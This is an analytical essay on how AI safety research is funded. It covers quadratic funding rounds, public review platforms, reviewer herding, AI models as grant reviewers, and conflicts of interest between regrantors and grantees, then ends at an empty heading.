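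This result holds only if donors spend their own money and act separately, and the pool pays the whole match. It fails if the organiser gives donors the money to spend or fixes the size of the pool. Quadratic funding may still be a reasonable way to reward broad support in those cases, but the formula isn't guaranteed to find the ideal amount.

Broad support is also a doubtful guide to the value of research. Forty people who used a mentoring scheme know whether it helped them, but perhaps four people in the world can tell whether a new approach to AI alignment is promising. Under this rule, a project backed by those four gets a tenth of the match that the mentoring scheme gets from its 40 users, even if both groups give the same total. An S-process evaluator or a regrantor with the same knowledge could fund the project alone.

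### The EA Community Choice round

Manifund tried quadratic funding in August 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. It gave half of the money to members of the effective altruism community to donate to projects that had helped them, and kept the other half to match their donations. According to *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, each person received $100 plus up to $700 in bonuses. People earned $100 bonuses for things like volunteering at a conference, working full-time at an effective altruism organisation, or already having a Manifund account. Participants could also add their own money, which Manifund matched under the same rule.

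The bonuses gave more influence to people already well established in the community. They may know more about its projects, but they also tend to know the same people, so their opinions are less independent. Speed also mattered because Manifund stopped handing out money when it reached $100,000, enough for 125 people at the highest rate or 1,000 at the lowest.

Arepo (2024), in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, describes dividing $600 with a partner who had tried to join after the money ran out. They spread it over many projects to send a signal about each. The formula favours this, because giving $600 to one project adds 24.5 to its sum of square roots, while giving $100 to each of six projects adds 10 to each project's sum. The couple published notes on most of the projects, and Arepo thought the round had revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community.

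The couple preferred animal welfare and concrete, well-planned projects to those about AI or the long-term future. Theirs was only one opinion, but at least one AI risk project also received little from the matching pool in Manifund's *EA Community Choice*. That project, which aimed to test and spread messages about reducing existential risk from AI, received $96. A forecasting project received $735, a biosecurity course $197, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours $2,566. Because 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on AI risk, some of the matching money supported that cause indirectly.

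These payments are a poor measure of how much the projects reduce risk. Manifund asked people what helped them personally, and far more people have used 80,000 Hours than a small messaging project. The formula magnifies such differences. If one project has ten times as many donors as another and everyone gives the same amount, its match is a hundred times as large.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has held simpler donation elections, in which users vote on how to divide a shared fund between charities. Voting is free, so people can easily support a charity they have barely heard of. The charities also work on many different causes, so an AI charity's result would depend more on how many voters care about AI more than, for instance, animal welfare than on how good the charity is at its work.

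### Collusion, fake accounts and popularity

Quadratic funding is vulnerable to anyone who can pretend to be several people. A donor who gives $100 from one account adds 100 to an otherwise unsupported project's result. If the donor splits it between ten accounts that give $10 each, the result is 1,000, and with a hundred accounts that give $1 each, it is 10,000. When an organiser gives every participant free money, each fake account also brings in at least another $100.

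Real people can achieve something similar by cooperating. Suppose two founders each have $100 and no other donors. If each gives $100 to their own project, each project scores 100. If each instead gives $50 to each project, both score 200, even though the total donated is the same. An outsider can't easily distinguish such a deal from sincere support for each other's work.

A reader asked Manifund how it would check people's claims to bonuses, prevent collusion and stop someone from creating 100 accounts. The organisers replied that they weren't very worried about abuse. That was reasonable for a round in which nobody received more than $800 and many participants knew each other. A round with millions of dollars would need identity checks and probably a limit on how much any group that always donates together could add to the match.

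Honest donors can still push the money towards whatever is already popular. If 100 donors have each given a project $1, another donor's dollar raises its result by 201, from 10,000 to 10,201, but would raise an unsupported project's result by only 1. People who want their donation to attract as much matching money as possible will therefore give to projects that already have more donors.

A contest run by Gitcoin, which holds public funding rounds for software projects, provides some evidence of popularity effects. Entrants used machine-learning models to predict the results of one round. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the important predictors included a project's number of contributors, the amount each had given in past rounds, and how much attention the project was getting online. This doesn't show that the crowd chose badly, since popular projects may be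 good. But if past popularity largely predicts a vote, the vote adds little new information and wouldn't help a funder find neglected AI safety researchers.

### Public reviews on grantmaking.ai

Reviews have an advantage over votes because the reader can see the reasons. Brooks compares grantmaking.ai to Crunchbase, a database of startups, with expert opinions added. Its team builds a profile of each organisation or researcher from public sources, and the people described can correct it and say how much money they need. Experienced reviewers publish lists of their favourite projects and explain their choices, and anyone else can comment or endorse. Brooks wants a donor with $500,000 to be able to find 15 projects that still need money and that several trusted people think are excellent.

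*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* invited the public to review applications to its first grant round in summer 2026. The round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, the money came from Anton Makiievskyi, who started the project, and three reviewers assessed the applications:

- Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb Research, wanted critiques, tests of AI systems and unusual ideas.
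- Ryan Kidd is the chief executive and a co-founder of MATS.
- Marcus Abramovitch is a trader and forecaster who has donated more than $1.5 million.

The organisers also set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to regrant. Members of the public could influence how the other $900,000 was spent, but only the chosen commenters among them could allocate any money themselves. This made the round more like a small panel with a public comment section than a vote. The arrangement protects against fake accounts, since a hundred identical comments wouldn't oblige a reviewer to fund anything. It also gives outsiders a reason to write careful reviews. Brooks hopes that people with no grantmaking experience will build a public record this way and later get budgets of their own.

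How well this works depends on how the organisers choose the best commenters. If they count endorsements, people will write what others already believe. If they judge by which predictions come true, commenters will have to wait a year or more for their reward. It is probably most practical for reviewers to pick the comments that changed their minds, although reviewers who dislike criticism would pick badly.

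People who applied by 13 July could expect a decision by 28 July. Manifund pays the grants to both individuals and organisations. Grantees must post a public update every quarter and report any other funding they receive while the round is open. Commenters will be able to compare their predictions with these updates, but grantees who received their money in late July would have owed only one by mid-November. One update is too little to show whether public comments improved the choice of grants. If the round went well, Brooks wanted to distribute about $1 million a month.

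One prospective applicant described a problem that neither votes nor comments solve. He worked on AI safety as a volunteer and would leave his job only if he could raise enough to live on, so a $5,000 grant was useless to him. He wanted funders to make pledges that took effect only once the total was high enough. Brooks advised him to state the lowest sum that would let him leave, such as $30,000 for six months, and get either all of it or nothing. That works if one funder is willing to pay the whole amount. Conditional pledges would let a crowd fund him when six people would each give $5,000 but nobody would give $30,000.

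Another reply in the same discussion said that money seemed more plentiful than great applicants. If so, helping donors compare existing applications will do less good than encouraging capable people to apply. The database may still save time, and donors could also use Manifund's *Trace*, which collects AI safety grants from public sources, to see who has already supported a project.

Publishing so much has drawbacks. Before the launch, Chris Leong asked Brooks how thoroughly the team had considered the harm it might do. Brooks listed poor reviews that could help harmful projects get money, public criticism that could hurt people, and applicants who treat the platform as a popularity contest. He thought all of these were manageable. The team was considering comments that only verified funders could see, and would remove anyone who didn't want a profile. The original plan was to make every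 application public, but the final rules let applicants keep sensitive details private.

Private comments would probably make reviewers more honest, especially about applicants they know. But they would also hide the reviewers' reasons from other donors and from newcomers who hope to learn how grantmaking works. It might be sensible to publish facts and arguments about a project but share doubts about someone's character only among funders.

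### Herding and hidden first scores

Public comments also make reviewers less independent. Suppose reviewers judge an application one after another, each with a 70% chance of forming the right impression, and each takes the earlier verdicts into account. If the first two say the project is bad, a third reviewer who privately likes it will reason that two opinions outweigh one, and say it is bad too. Every reviewer after that is in the same position. The verdicts after the first two add no information, but a donor who counts them will see overwhelming agreement.

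The first two reviewers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, and the next two reviewers effectively start again. The group therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, however many people join in. If 11 reviewers judged separately and took a majority vote, they would be right 92% of the time, and 101 reviewers doing the same would almost never be wrong.

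Real reviewers also give reasons for their verdicts. If one comments that the applicant's last paper contained a serious error, others can check, and one well-informed objection can reverse a long run of praise. But a comment like "great team, strongly endorse" gives them only the verdict. Endorsements from famous people cause the most herding, because others reasonably assume the endorsers know more. Applicants with well-known names or employers benefit in the same way before anyone has commented.

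A reader of the launch post suggested that grantmaking.ai collect reviewers' first opinions privately, then compare them with their opinions after the discussion. Brooks said the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but had decided against it for that round, and might do it later. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers once used a similar procedure, in which they mostly scored applications separately, from −5 to +5, and then met to discuss any that at least one of them liked.

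Hidden first scores take little effort to collect and would keep most of the benefits of discussion. They would also help the organisers test whether discussion improves reviewers' judgement. If reviewers' final opinions predicted grantees' progress better than their first ones did, that would be evidence that the discussion helped. If everyone merely moved towards the most famous reviewer's opinion and the predictions got no better, the organisers could save time by skipping the discussion. The main drawback is that reviewers couldn't leave an application to someone who had already studied it. Three busy reviewers might reasonably want to do that with a $5,000 request, so the organisers could reserve the procedure for larger or riskier grants.

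Hiding applicants' names is harder to recommend. It would stop reviewers from favouring people they had heard of, but funders often base a small grant to an individual on the applicant's earlier work. Reviewers could score the plan before seeing who wrote it. Even this would fail when an application describes research that everyone in the field recognises.

Money can influence judgement as much as names do, as it did when Austin valued the 2023 forecasting projects. Platforms that show how much a project has received may cause the same mistake. Without the figure, donors can't tell whether a project still needs money, so it would be better to reveal it after reviewers have given their first scores than to hide it altogether.

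### AI models as reviewers

AI models already play a small part in this process. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders relied on AI summaries of applications, and Manifund asked Claude to rank its past regrants. Brooks expects AI agents to do much more within a year or two. He imagines them updating profiles, sorting new applications, noticing when an organisation is running out of money and matching projects to a donor's interests. He has also suggested using an AI model to screen comments before they appear.

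Outside AI safety, people have used AI agents to allocate donations. Giveth, a donation platform, pools the gifts to a cause and uses an AI agent to distribute them. Giveth's *How It Works* lists factors the agent considers, including a project's description, evidence of its impact, how often it posts updates and how active it is on social media. A commenter on the grantmaking.ai announcement described his experiment, zooidfund, in which AI agents choose humanitarian appeals and donate to them directly. Neither example is evidence that AI models can pick good AI safety research, whose results are much harder to check than whether a family received help.

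Applicants could easily exploit an automated reviewer applying Giveth's criteria, because a project can post more often without doing better work. Researchers studying sensitive topics may have good reason to post nothing. A busy account can fool human reviewers too, but applicants can test their wording on an AI model hundreds of times before submitting.

An AI model can read every application in full, which few volunteer reviewers have time to do. But running it many times is not equivalent to asking many independent reviewers. If the errors of 100 runs have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 5%. Using different models should help somewhat, but they learn from much of the same text. AI summaries can also make human reviewers less independent. If ten people read the same summary and it leaves out an important weakness, all ten are likely to miss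 it.

The models in Gitcoin's contest had a different limitation. They predicted how a funding round would turn out, so even a perfect model would have reproduced the crowd's choices, including its mistakes. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* recommends adding a prediction contest to any public round because it scales up cheaply. The predictions could help spot surprises. An application probably deserves a closer look if a model predicts it will do badly but two careful reviewers love it.

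It is hard to test AI models' judgment on past grants, because their training data may include how those grants turned out. A model trained on reports of Timaeus's later success will rank the original application highly without having judged it well. A fairer test would have the model score new applications before the reviewers do, keep its scores hidden, and compare both sets of scores with the grantees' results a few years later. Until someone does this, AI models are safest to use for tasks that a person can check quickly, such as finding missing budgets, duplicate applications and claims that contradict an applicant's earlier reports.

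## Conflicts of interest

Human reviewers in AI safety have quite often taught, employed or shared a house with an applicant, which an AI reviewer has never done. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defined a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived clash between someone's private interests and their duties to the organisation. A grantmaker whose husband runs a charity she is assessing has a conflict even if she judges it fairly.

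Private interests include reputation and friendship as well as money, though some rules cover only money. The University of Manitoba's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Revised Financial Conflict of Interest Regulations* describes a United States regulation meant to ensure that nobody could reasonably expect a researcher's financial interests to bias the research. The regulation applies even before anyone has shown that an interest changed a result.

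A conflict of interest is different from bias, which is a systematic error in judgement. A grantmaker who knows no mathematicians may still overrate mathematical research. Favouritism means giving people an advantage because of their relationship to you. Private knowledge is useful to donors. For example, a mentor may know that a former student finishes what he starts. But the relationship that gives the mentor this knowledge also makes bias and favouritism more likely.

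Conflicts of interest are a particular difficulty for regranting, which is meant to use private knowledge. Richardson calls Hubinger's funding of his former student Hoogland "the sweet spot for regranting".

A reviewer with a conflict of interest can still be more accurate than one without. Suppose reviewers score projects out of ten. A stranger's scores are right on average but have a typical error of 2 points. A mentor's scores for a student have a typical random error of 1 point and are also 1 point too high on average. The mentor's total typical error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, which is smaller than the stranger's. The mentor remains more accurate until the bias reaches about 1.7 points. But the bias can still lead the mentor to choose the wrong project. If the student's project deserves a 6, the mentor gives it a 7 on average, which ranks it above an unknown applicant's project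 that deserves a 6.5.

### Ties between funders and grantees

Most of these ties are known because the people involved published them, and none shows that anyone acted improperly.

Hubinger mentored Hoogland through MATS. Ryan Kidd, another of Timaeus's first funders, helps run MATS, so he also had some interest in its former scholars doing well. Rachel Weinberg, a third funder, was Manifund's founding engineer and is married to Austin Chen, as Manifund mentions in its 2026 wish list of regrantors. Her ties were to Manifund and gave her no obvious interest in Timaeus.

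Richardson notes that two researchers outside the group of funders, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, also endorsed Hoogland's plan. Hubinger's private interest seems weak here compared with his knowledge of Hoogland. Timaeus's later success suggests Hubinger judged well, though a conflict exists whether or not the grant succeeds.

Neel Nanda funded two researchers he was supervising at the time. Manifund's *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning* records his grant of $19,200, which paid each of them $4,800 a month for two months to work on a paper about subliminal learning while the main MATS programme wasn't paying them. Nanda called this "an obvious conflict of interest" but wasn't very worried, because he made no money from it and has a higher standard for mentoring people than for funding them.

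A rule limited to financial interests wouldn't cover this grant, but Open Philanthropy's definition would, because a good paper helps the supervisor's reputation. Nanda's point about standards is sensible, but if he overrated the two researchers when he chose to mentor them, he would probably overrate them again when deciding whether to pay them, so someone else's opinion would have been more reassuring. In Manifund's *Compute funding for five mentored AI safety research projects*, a different mentor asked for $83,332 for mentees' research costs, including a 20% reserve to move between projects. Manifund approved the request and called funding mentees' projects a good way to build the field.

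Contract work can create conflicts too. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla both work for the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*. Larsen gave Lightcone $10,000 from his regranting budget and disclosed that Lightcone was still doing contract work with his employer. He added that the grant was for general support, not payment for services. Mangla gave $50,000, and together they supplied 44% of the $135,000 that Lightcone received from regrantors in the 2025 cycle.

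In an unusually candid disclosure on Manifund, Mangla wrote that working with Lightcone had made her think more highly of it and had probably influenced her decision. She also hoped Lightcone could do more web work for projects like her employer's. A client who sees a contractor's work every week knows a lot about its quality, but also benefits if someone else's money keeps the contractor in business.

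In 2024, Kidd disclosed that he was on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI and advised several other projects. When he funded a project to measure the impact of AI safety organisations, he paid only part of the cost, to leave room for other donors and reduce his conflict of interest. He also asked for the main results to be public so that others could spot errors. He pointed out that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of projects he had funded, which gave him an interest in how such studies turned out.

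Kidd paid the full cost of a weekend course in Australia, although he was an unpaid adviser to the organiser's group. He thought he knew the Australian talent pool better than other funders did. Sharing the cost might have brought in donors who knew less but had no tie to the group.

Conflicts can also work against an applicant. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety and is in some ways a rival to MATS. He compared the two programmes openly and declared no conflict. A regrantor in his position would have had more reason to refuse the grant. Refusals usually leave no public record, so publishing the reasons for grants does little to help applicants turned down by a competitor.

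### The same people on both sides

AI safety is a small field, and people often move between giving and receiving money. Manifund says many of its 2025 regrantors began as its grantees. The roles in the table weren't all held at the same time.

| Person | Helped decide on grants as | Sought or received money for |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | Manifund regrantor, grantmaking.ai reviewer | MATS |
| Gavin Leech | Manifund regrantor, grantmaking.ai reviewer | A survey of AI safety research |
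| Marius Hobbhahn | Manifund regrantor | Apollo Research |
| Adam Gleave | Donor lottery winner, Long-Term Future Fund manager, Manifund regrantor | FAR.AI |
| Ethan Perez | Manifund regrantor | Work funded through Manifund |
| Oliver Habryka | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender, Lightcone Commons evaluator | Lightcone Infrastructure |

Kidd helped to fund Leech's survey and later reviewed applications alongside him for grantmaking.ai. Their fellow reviewer, Marcus Abramovitch, is also a Manifund regrantor, so an applicant who had failed to impress regrantors might be judged by some of the same people on the new platform. Outsiders can point out a tie in grantmaking.ai's public comments, but only if they know about it.

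Manifund wants more of this movement, and its wish list for 2026 includes Hoogland and Linchuan Zhang, a former Long-Term Future Fund manager. Manifund admits that it "might be biased" in liking Zhang's early grant to its sister company, Manifold Markets. Successful founders probably know promising people, but a rule against funding your own organisation wouldn't stop two regrantors from funding each other's.

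### Staff of AI companies

Manifund says in *Regranting in 2026* that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. They learn from their work which tools and researchers are useful, but their grants can also help their employers.

Apollo Research is the clearest example. Two of the three regrantors who backed it in 2023, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic, and Apollo later tested Anthropic's models. An AI company could benefit from having a friendly outside tester, and a tester might hesitate to criticise its funders' employer. But people who build AI models are among the best judges of whether a test would catch a dangerous model. The regrants were only about 14% of Apollo's known early money, so Apollo didn't depend on them.

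Other cases are milder. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, gave about $7,000 for SAELens and related projects. SAELens is research software whose creator had worked with DeepMind. Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Forethought and said on Manifund that its work had strongly influenced his own safety research. Both companies may benefit from research they didn't pay for, but so may everyone else who uses it. The conflict would be much more troubling if staff used a regranting budget to fund advocacy against a law their employer disliked.

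Self-funded regranting, the subject of Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, removes most of the conflict, because someone who gives their own money to a friend's project breaks no duty to another donor. But other funders may still mistake the gift for an independent endorsement.

### Lightcone's two roles

Lightcone Infrastructure seeks donations and also runs a platform that helps other people donate. It needed about $2 million for 2026, hoped for $3 million, and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It said that many institutions had stopped or reduced their funding because of political or institutional constraints, and that it relied on individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million, up to $325,000.

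Lightcone Commons put Lightcone in regular contact with rich potential donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, who had also funded the round in which Lightcone was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest grantee. Lightcone therefore provides a service to people whose donations it needs.

Lightcone also has a financial interest in the size of the rounds. Manifund estimates the platform's 2026 grants at $45 million, which would bring in up to $1.35 million at the 3% platform fee, before discounts and the cost of running the platform. The fee is the same whoever receives the grants, so it gives Lightcone a reason to encourage giving in general but not to favor a particular project.

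The choice of evaluators is more sensitive. Habryka chooses most of them and is one himself. His first list included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also depends on donations and had received Lightcone's help launching a book. The list also included Caleb Parikh, who runs two of the funds contributing to the round. Parikh is more like a funder's representative, although his funds' grantees may also be applying.

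The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, sets no rule on whether evaluators may recommend their own organisations, though the platform may have adopted one since. The platform's main protection is that funders and evaluators can see everyone's funding order by default. If Habryka ranked Lightcone first, funders would notice and could send less money through him. Nobody has to stay out of a decision, so no expertise is lost. But evaluators can use pseudonyms, which could hide their ties from funders, and nobody can block another funder's grant.

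A written list of each evaluator's ties would help a newly rich AI company employee more than it would help Tallinn or Moskovitz, who have given away money for years and presumably know who works with whom. The employee may be using the platform to find out whom to trust.

Habryka's competitors have interests of their own. A Manifund board member who commented on Lightcone's plans said they would prefer Manifund to do the additional funding work. They disclosed a "natural bias" and said they did not know how strong it was.

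### Rules at the funding bodies

Manifund handles conflicts of interest mainly through public disclosure. A write-up by Hubinger on Manifund shows that the form regrantors use to explain their grants has a heading for conflicts of interest. Manifund says that regrantors may fund their own projects, but that it examines these grants more closely before paying. It can veto any grant but says it will "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement".

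Charity law sets a minimum standard. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* requires recipients to promise that the money won't enrich insiders or give anyone an improper private benefit. This rules out sending money to the regrantor's own bank account through a sham project, but not funding someone in the hope of gaining a grateful collaborator. Manifund's rules led to the disclosure of the Nanda, Larsen and Mangla ties without excluding anyone who knew the work. But readers know about a tie only if the regrantor mentions it or they had already heard of it, and they usually find out after the regrantor has decided.

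The Survival and Flourishing Fund used recusal in an earlier round that allocated $9.6 million. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start, and the group voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't otherwise join the discussion or fund the applicant. Habryka was a recommender in that round and Lightcone received money, so under this rule the money had to come through other recommenders.

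Recusal costs less in the S-process than in a committee that needs most members to agree. In the earlier worked example, Ines and Tom divided $200,000, and Ines's enthusiasm brought the research lab $100,000. Suppose she has to recuse herself from the lab:

1. Ines's first $50,000 goes to the training course (7).
2. Tom's goes to the policy group (8).
3. Ines's next $50,000 also goes to the course (5).
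4. Tom's goes to the lab (5), because he values the policy group's second $50,000 at only 4.

The lab still gets $50,000, half as much as before. If Tom had never looked at the lab, it would have got nothing.

The vote can catch a close working relationship that the written rules didn't anticipate, provided someone declares it. But most recommenders in that round stayed anonymous, so outsiders couldn't check for ties that the group had missed or accepted. A rule that covers only clear conflicts also makes vaguer ties more valuable, and one of the recommenders concluded that applicants who want money should get to know insiders without creating a clear conflict.

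Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund abstained from scoring applications where they had a conflict. The Long-Term Future Fund's *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a draft published for comment, tried to set out what should count:

- **Recusal:** a manager has a close family tie to the applicant, or a romantic relationship that is continuing or ended less than a year ago.
- **Public disclosure if the manager stays involved and the fund makes the grant:** they share a home, are close friends, have worked together for more than 50 hours on a project, or had a substantial romance that ended more than a year ago.
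- **No duty to disclose:** they are ordinary friends.

The draft also encouraged managers to consider subtler influences, such as feeling indebted to an applicant, competing with their organisation, or expecting to find it unusually hard to reject them. Under these rules, Hubinger and Nanda would probably have had to disclose their mentoring but could still have voted. Larsen and Mangla's ties would also have called for disclosure if they had worked on the shared projects themselves. Letting these people take part keeps their expertise in the decision. But the fund generally wouldn't have published recusals, so donors would have learned least about the relationships close enough to require one.

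Open Philanthropy used a wider range of responses. Its grant investigators had to list family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and mentees, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decided whether an investigator should tell the other approvers, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdraw. This depended partly on whether another suitable reviewer was available. Staff also had to disclose gifts worth more than $50, and the policy on personal investments covered impact certificates. These rules would catch all the mentoring cases, but outsiders could see only a summary of them, not how staff applied them to a particular grant. They also require a legal team, which a small platform may not have.

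Some grantmakers outside AI safety are stricter. Stanford Impact Labs' *SIL Investments* bars people with a conflict from both reviewing and deciding on proposals.

### Recusal or disclosure

The fund manager who drafted the Long-Term Future Fund policy argued that recusal is a poor remedy because it removes the people who know the most. Usually only one manager investigated each application in depth, and sometimes only one had the skills to do so. If that person withdrew, even a good grant was much less likely to be made. Recusal would therefore put applicants at a disadvantage for working closely with grantmakers, and give grantmakers a reason to avoid close involvement with the projects they found most promising.

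The manager's example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. The manager believed that Open Philanthropy staff had helped with the projects that grew into the center, and so were the best informed about whether to fund it. The manager preferred to disclose such ties, put more work into grants with a conflict of interest, and veto any that seemed to result from the conflict.

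A commenter found the draft too lax and thought managers should recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. The recused manager could still tell the other managers about the applicant, and the others could still vote for the grant and would have to investigate it more carefully. Vetoes, by contrast, work only if colleagues notice a problem and are willing to act. The commenter also pointed out that publishing personal relationships invades the privacy of applicants as well as managers.

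The drafter replied that in practice, recused managers stop arguing for a grant, and that busy part-time managers can't learn everything a colleague knows. This is a good argument against strict recusal in a committee of five. It is weaker for the S-process, where one other recommender can take over. It hardly applies to the small group of regrantors who fund each other's projects, since several of them usually know the applicant and could give a second opinion.

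When a conflict is only disclosed, readers have to estimate for themselves how much it biased the judgment. In the earlier example, a donor who knows that a mentor's scores run 1 point high can subtract the point, but a donor who reads only "I supervised this work" doesn't know how much to subtract. Donors who have already given their money can do little with the information except choose a different regrantor next year. And if everyone in a small group discloses that they know everyone else, readers can't use the disclosures to tell a risky grant from an ordinary one. Disclosures are still useful to later funders, who can discount an endorsement from a grantee's friend or business partner.

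A second opinion on larger grants would be a reasonable compromise. A regrantor who is the applicant's mentor or client would explain the case for the grant, and someone without a tie would decide. Small travel grants could go ahead with disclosure alone, because checking them would cost more than the money that might be wasted. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, about 64 of the 146 grants were for roughly $10,000 or more. Even if all of these had involved a tie, reviewing each for two hours would have taken 128 hours over 15 months. Finding reviewers might be harder than finding the time, because anyone who knows enough to judge the work may well be another friend of the applicant. Manifund could instead ask a well-informed sceptic of the research approach to review the grant, and let the regrantor answer the objections in public.

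## Accountability and quality control

In April 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of two mathematics olympiads, and $20,000 for work on preventing burnout. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the Centre for Effective Altruism, which held the money, approved neither grant but paid out $875,150 for others. The managers explained their recommendations to donors, but the Centre was legally responsible for the money and made the final decisions. Neither the managers nor the Centre had the job of checking later whether the grants had worked.

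The table shows who has each of these duties under the newer mechanisms.

| Who decides | Who is legally answerable | Who must explain the decision | Who finds out whether it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winner | The host charity | Nobody, though some winners publish reports | The winner, if they follow up |
| Regrantor | The charity that pays, such as Manifund | The regrantor, in public on Manifund | Manifund's staff, for a few selected grants |
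| S-process recommender | The funders and charities that pay | The recommender, to colleagues and funders | Nobody in particular, unless the project reapplies |
| Retroactive funder | The funder, or the charity that pays for it | The funder, by custom | The funder, before paying |
| Crowd | The charity that pays | Reviewers give reasons, but voters needn't | The platform, if it asks for updates |

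Legal responsibility affects which grants people consider. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, the fund's departing head, says that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only grants the host charity could easily handle. He thinks the charity's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it. A lottery host can also refuse a winner's choice. These checks keep the money within the law but don't ensure that a grant achieves anything.

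### Projects that other funders have turned down

Scott Alexander received 656 applications for one round of his own grants and found five people who knew enough biology to assess the biology proposals. They recommended a project whose science looked sound. Alexander's friend Misha, who invests his own money in startups, then asked why the team needed more money. An incubator known for funding its teams well had backed the team a few years earlier, and recent reports no longer mentioned an impressive executive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Misha thought the simplest explanation was that the incubator had lost faith in the team. He was guessing from public clues, but the biologists hadn't considered the question.

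Misha suspected adverse selection, in which the projects still seeking money tend to be those that better-informed funders have already declined. Suppose 60 out of 100 projects are good, and all 100 first apply to a well-informed funder who backs 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. That funder takes 54 good projects and 12 bad ones. Only 6 of the remaining 34 are good, so the chance that a project is good falls from 60% to 18%. If only a quarter of the projects had applied to that funder first, the chance would be 56%, and adverse selection would hardly matter.

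The obvious remedy is to ask the other funders, as *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends. This can reveal a missed deadline or a founder who left. It works less well when the other funder's reasons are secret or take too long to explain, and it can't help with a new project that nobody else has assessed.

Asking other funders about a project can also make a funder's judgment less independent. Some applicants wanted a token sum from Alexander so that they could tell richer funders he supported them. He worried that a third grantmaker might approve a project mainly because two others had, and that the applicant would then cite all three approvals to a fourth. A funder should therefore ask what others know about a project before asking whether they funded it.

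### Why the best-looking project is worse than it looks

Even a lone funder faces the optimiser's curse, which Drescher suspected in the GiveWiki's scores: the highest of many noisy ratings is probably too high. To correct for this, a funder should move each rating towards the average:

expected quality = rating × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the average project has a quality of 0, and true quality and rating error have the same variance (spread), a project's expected quality is half its rating. For example, a project rated 2 has an expected quality of 1.

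Alexander's round gives a rough idea of how large the correction should be. His five biology reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.55 with each other, while his own guesses correlated at only 0.15 with theirs. If the reviewers' errors were independent, 55% of the variation in one reviewer's ratings reflected real quality, so a project that one of them rated 2 was worth about 1.1, and a project that all five rated 2 on average was worth about 1.7. But three of the five already knew each other and may have shared some errors, so the right correction was probably larger. On three proposals, one reviewer gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest.

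The correction doesn't change the order of the list if every rating is equally noisy. With 200 applications and a correction of one half, the top-rated project would, on average, have a rating of about 3.9 and a true value of about 1.9, so it would still be well worth funding. The order can change when reviewers know some applicants better than others. Suppose a stranger's project is rated 3, but the error in that rating has four times the variance of quality, and a familiar applicant's project is rated 1.5, with an error variance half that of quality. The stranger's project has an expected value of 0.6 and the familiar applicant's has an expected value of 1, so the familiar applicant's project should rank higher.

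This correction is statistically sound, but it favours people the reviewers already know. A funder who wants to find overlooked projects can reduce the error by spending more time on the stranger's application, or can make a small first grant and judge the results. The correction also assumes that quality follows a bell curve. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, and reviewers rarely make enormous errors, an exceptional rating is more likely to be accurate and needs a smaller discount.

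### How many hours an application needs

The Centre for Effective Altruism started EA Grants in 2017 to fund individuals and small projects. In the first round, the Centre received 722 applications, rejected 413 on a first reading, interviewed 63 candidates and funded 22. This took about 740 staff hours, or one hour per application and 34 hours per grant, although much of that time went on setting up the programme. An Open Philanthropy staff member roughly guessed that the organisation's own grants took 13 to 75 hours each.

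An average of one hour is reasonable if reviewers divide the time unevenly. For a round of 200 applications, they might spend:

- 15 minutes on a first reading of each (50 hours)
- two more hours on each of the 60 most promising (120 hours)
- ten more hours on each of 15 that are large, risky or hard to judge (150 hours)

If reviewing a $2 million round takes 320 hours, each of six reviewers would work about 53 hours, compared with the nominal 30 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At $100 an hour, the review would cost $32,000, or 1.6% of the round. A ten-hour investigation of a $5,000 request would cost $1,000, a fifth of the grant, so small requests need a quick decision unless they could do harm.

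*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding exceptional projects. Moving $1 million from a project that just meets the funder's standard to one that is ten times as good adds as much value as giving another $9 million to projects that just meet the standard. Moving it to one that is only 1.5 times as good adds the equivalent of $500,000. On this view, reviewers should stop investigating a project once they know it is borderline and harmless. Many of the post's claims are, by its own account, based on reasoning and not experience, and noise in the ratings may make a project look ten times as good when it isn't. But the arithmetic is a good argument against spending most of a round's hours on close calls.

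### Public reasons and private decisions

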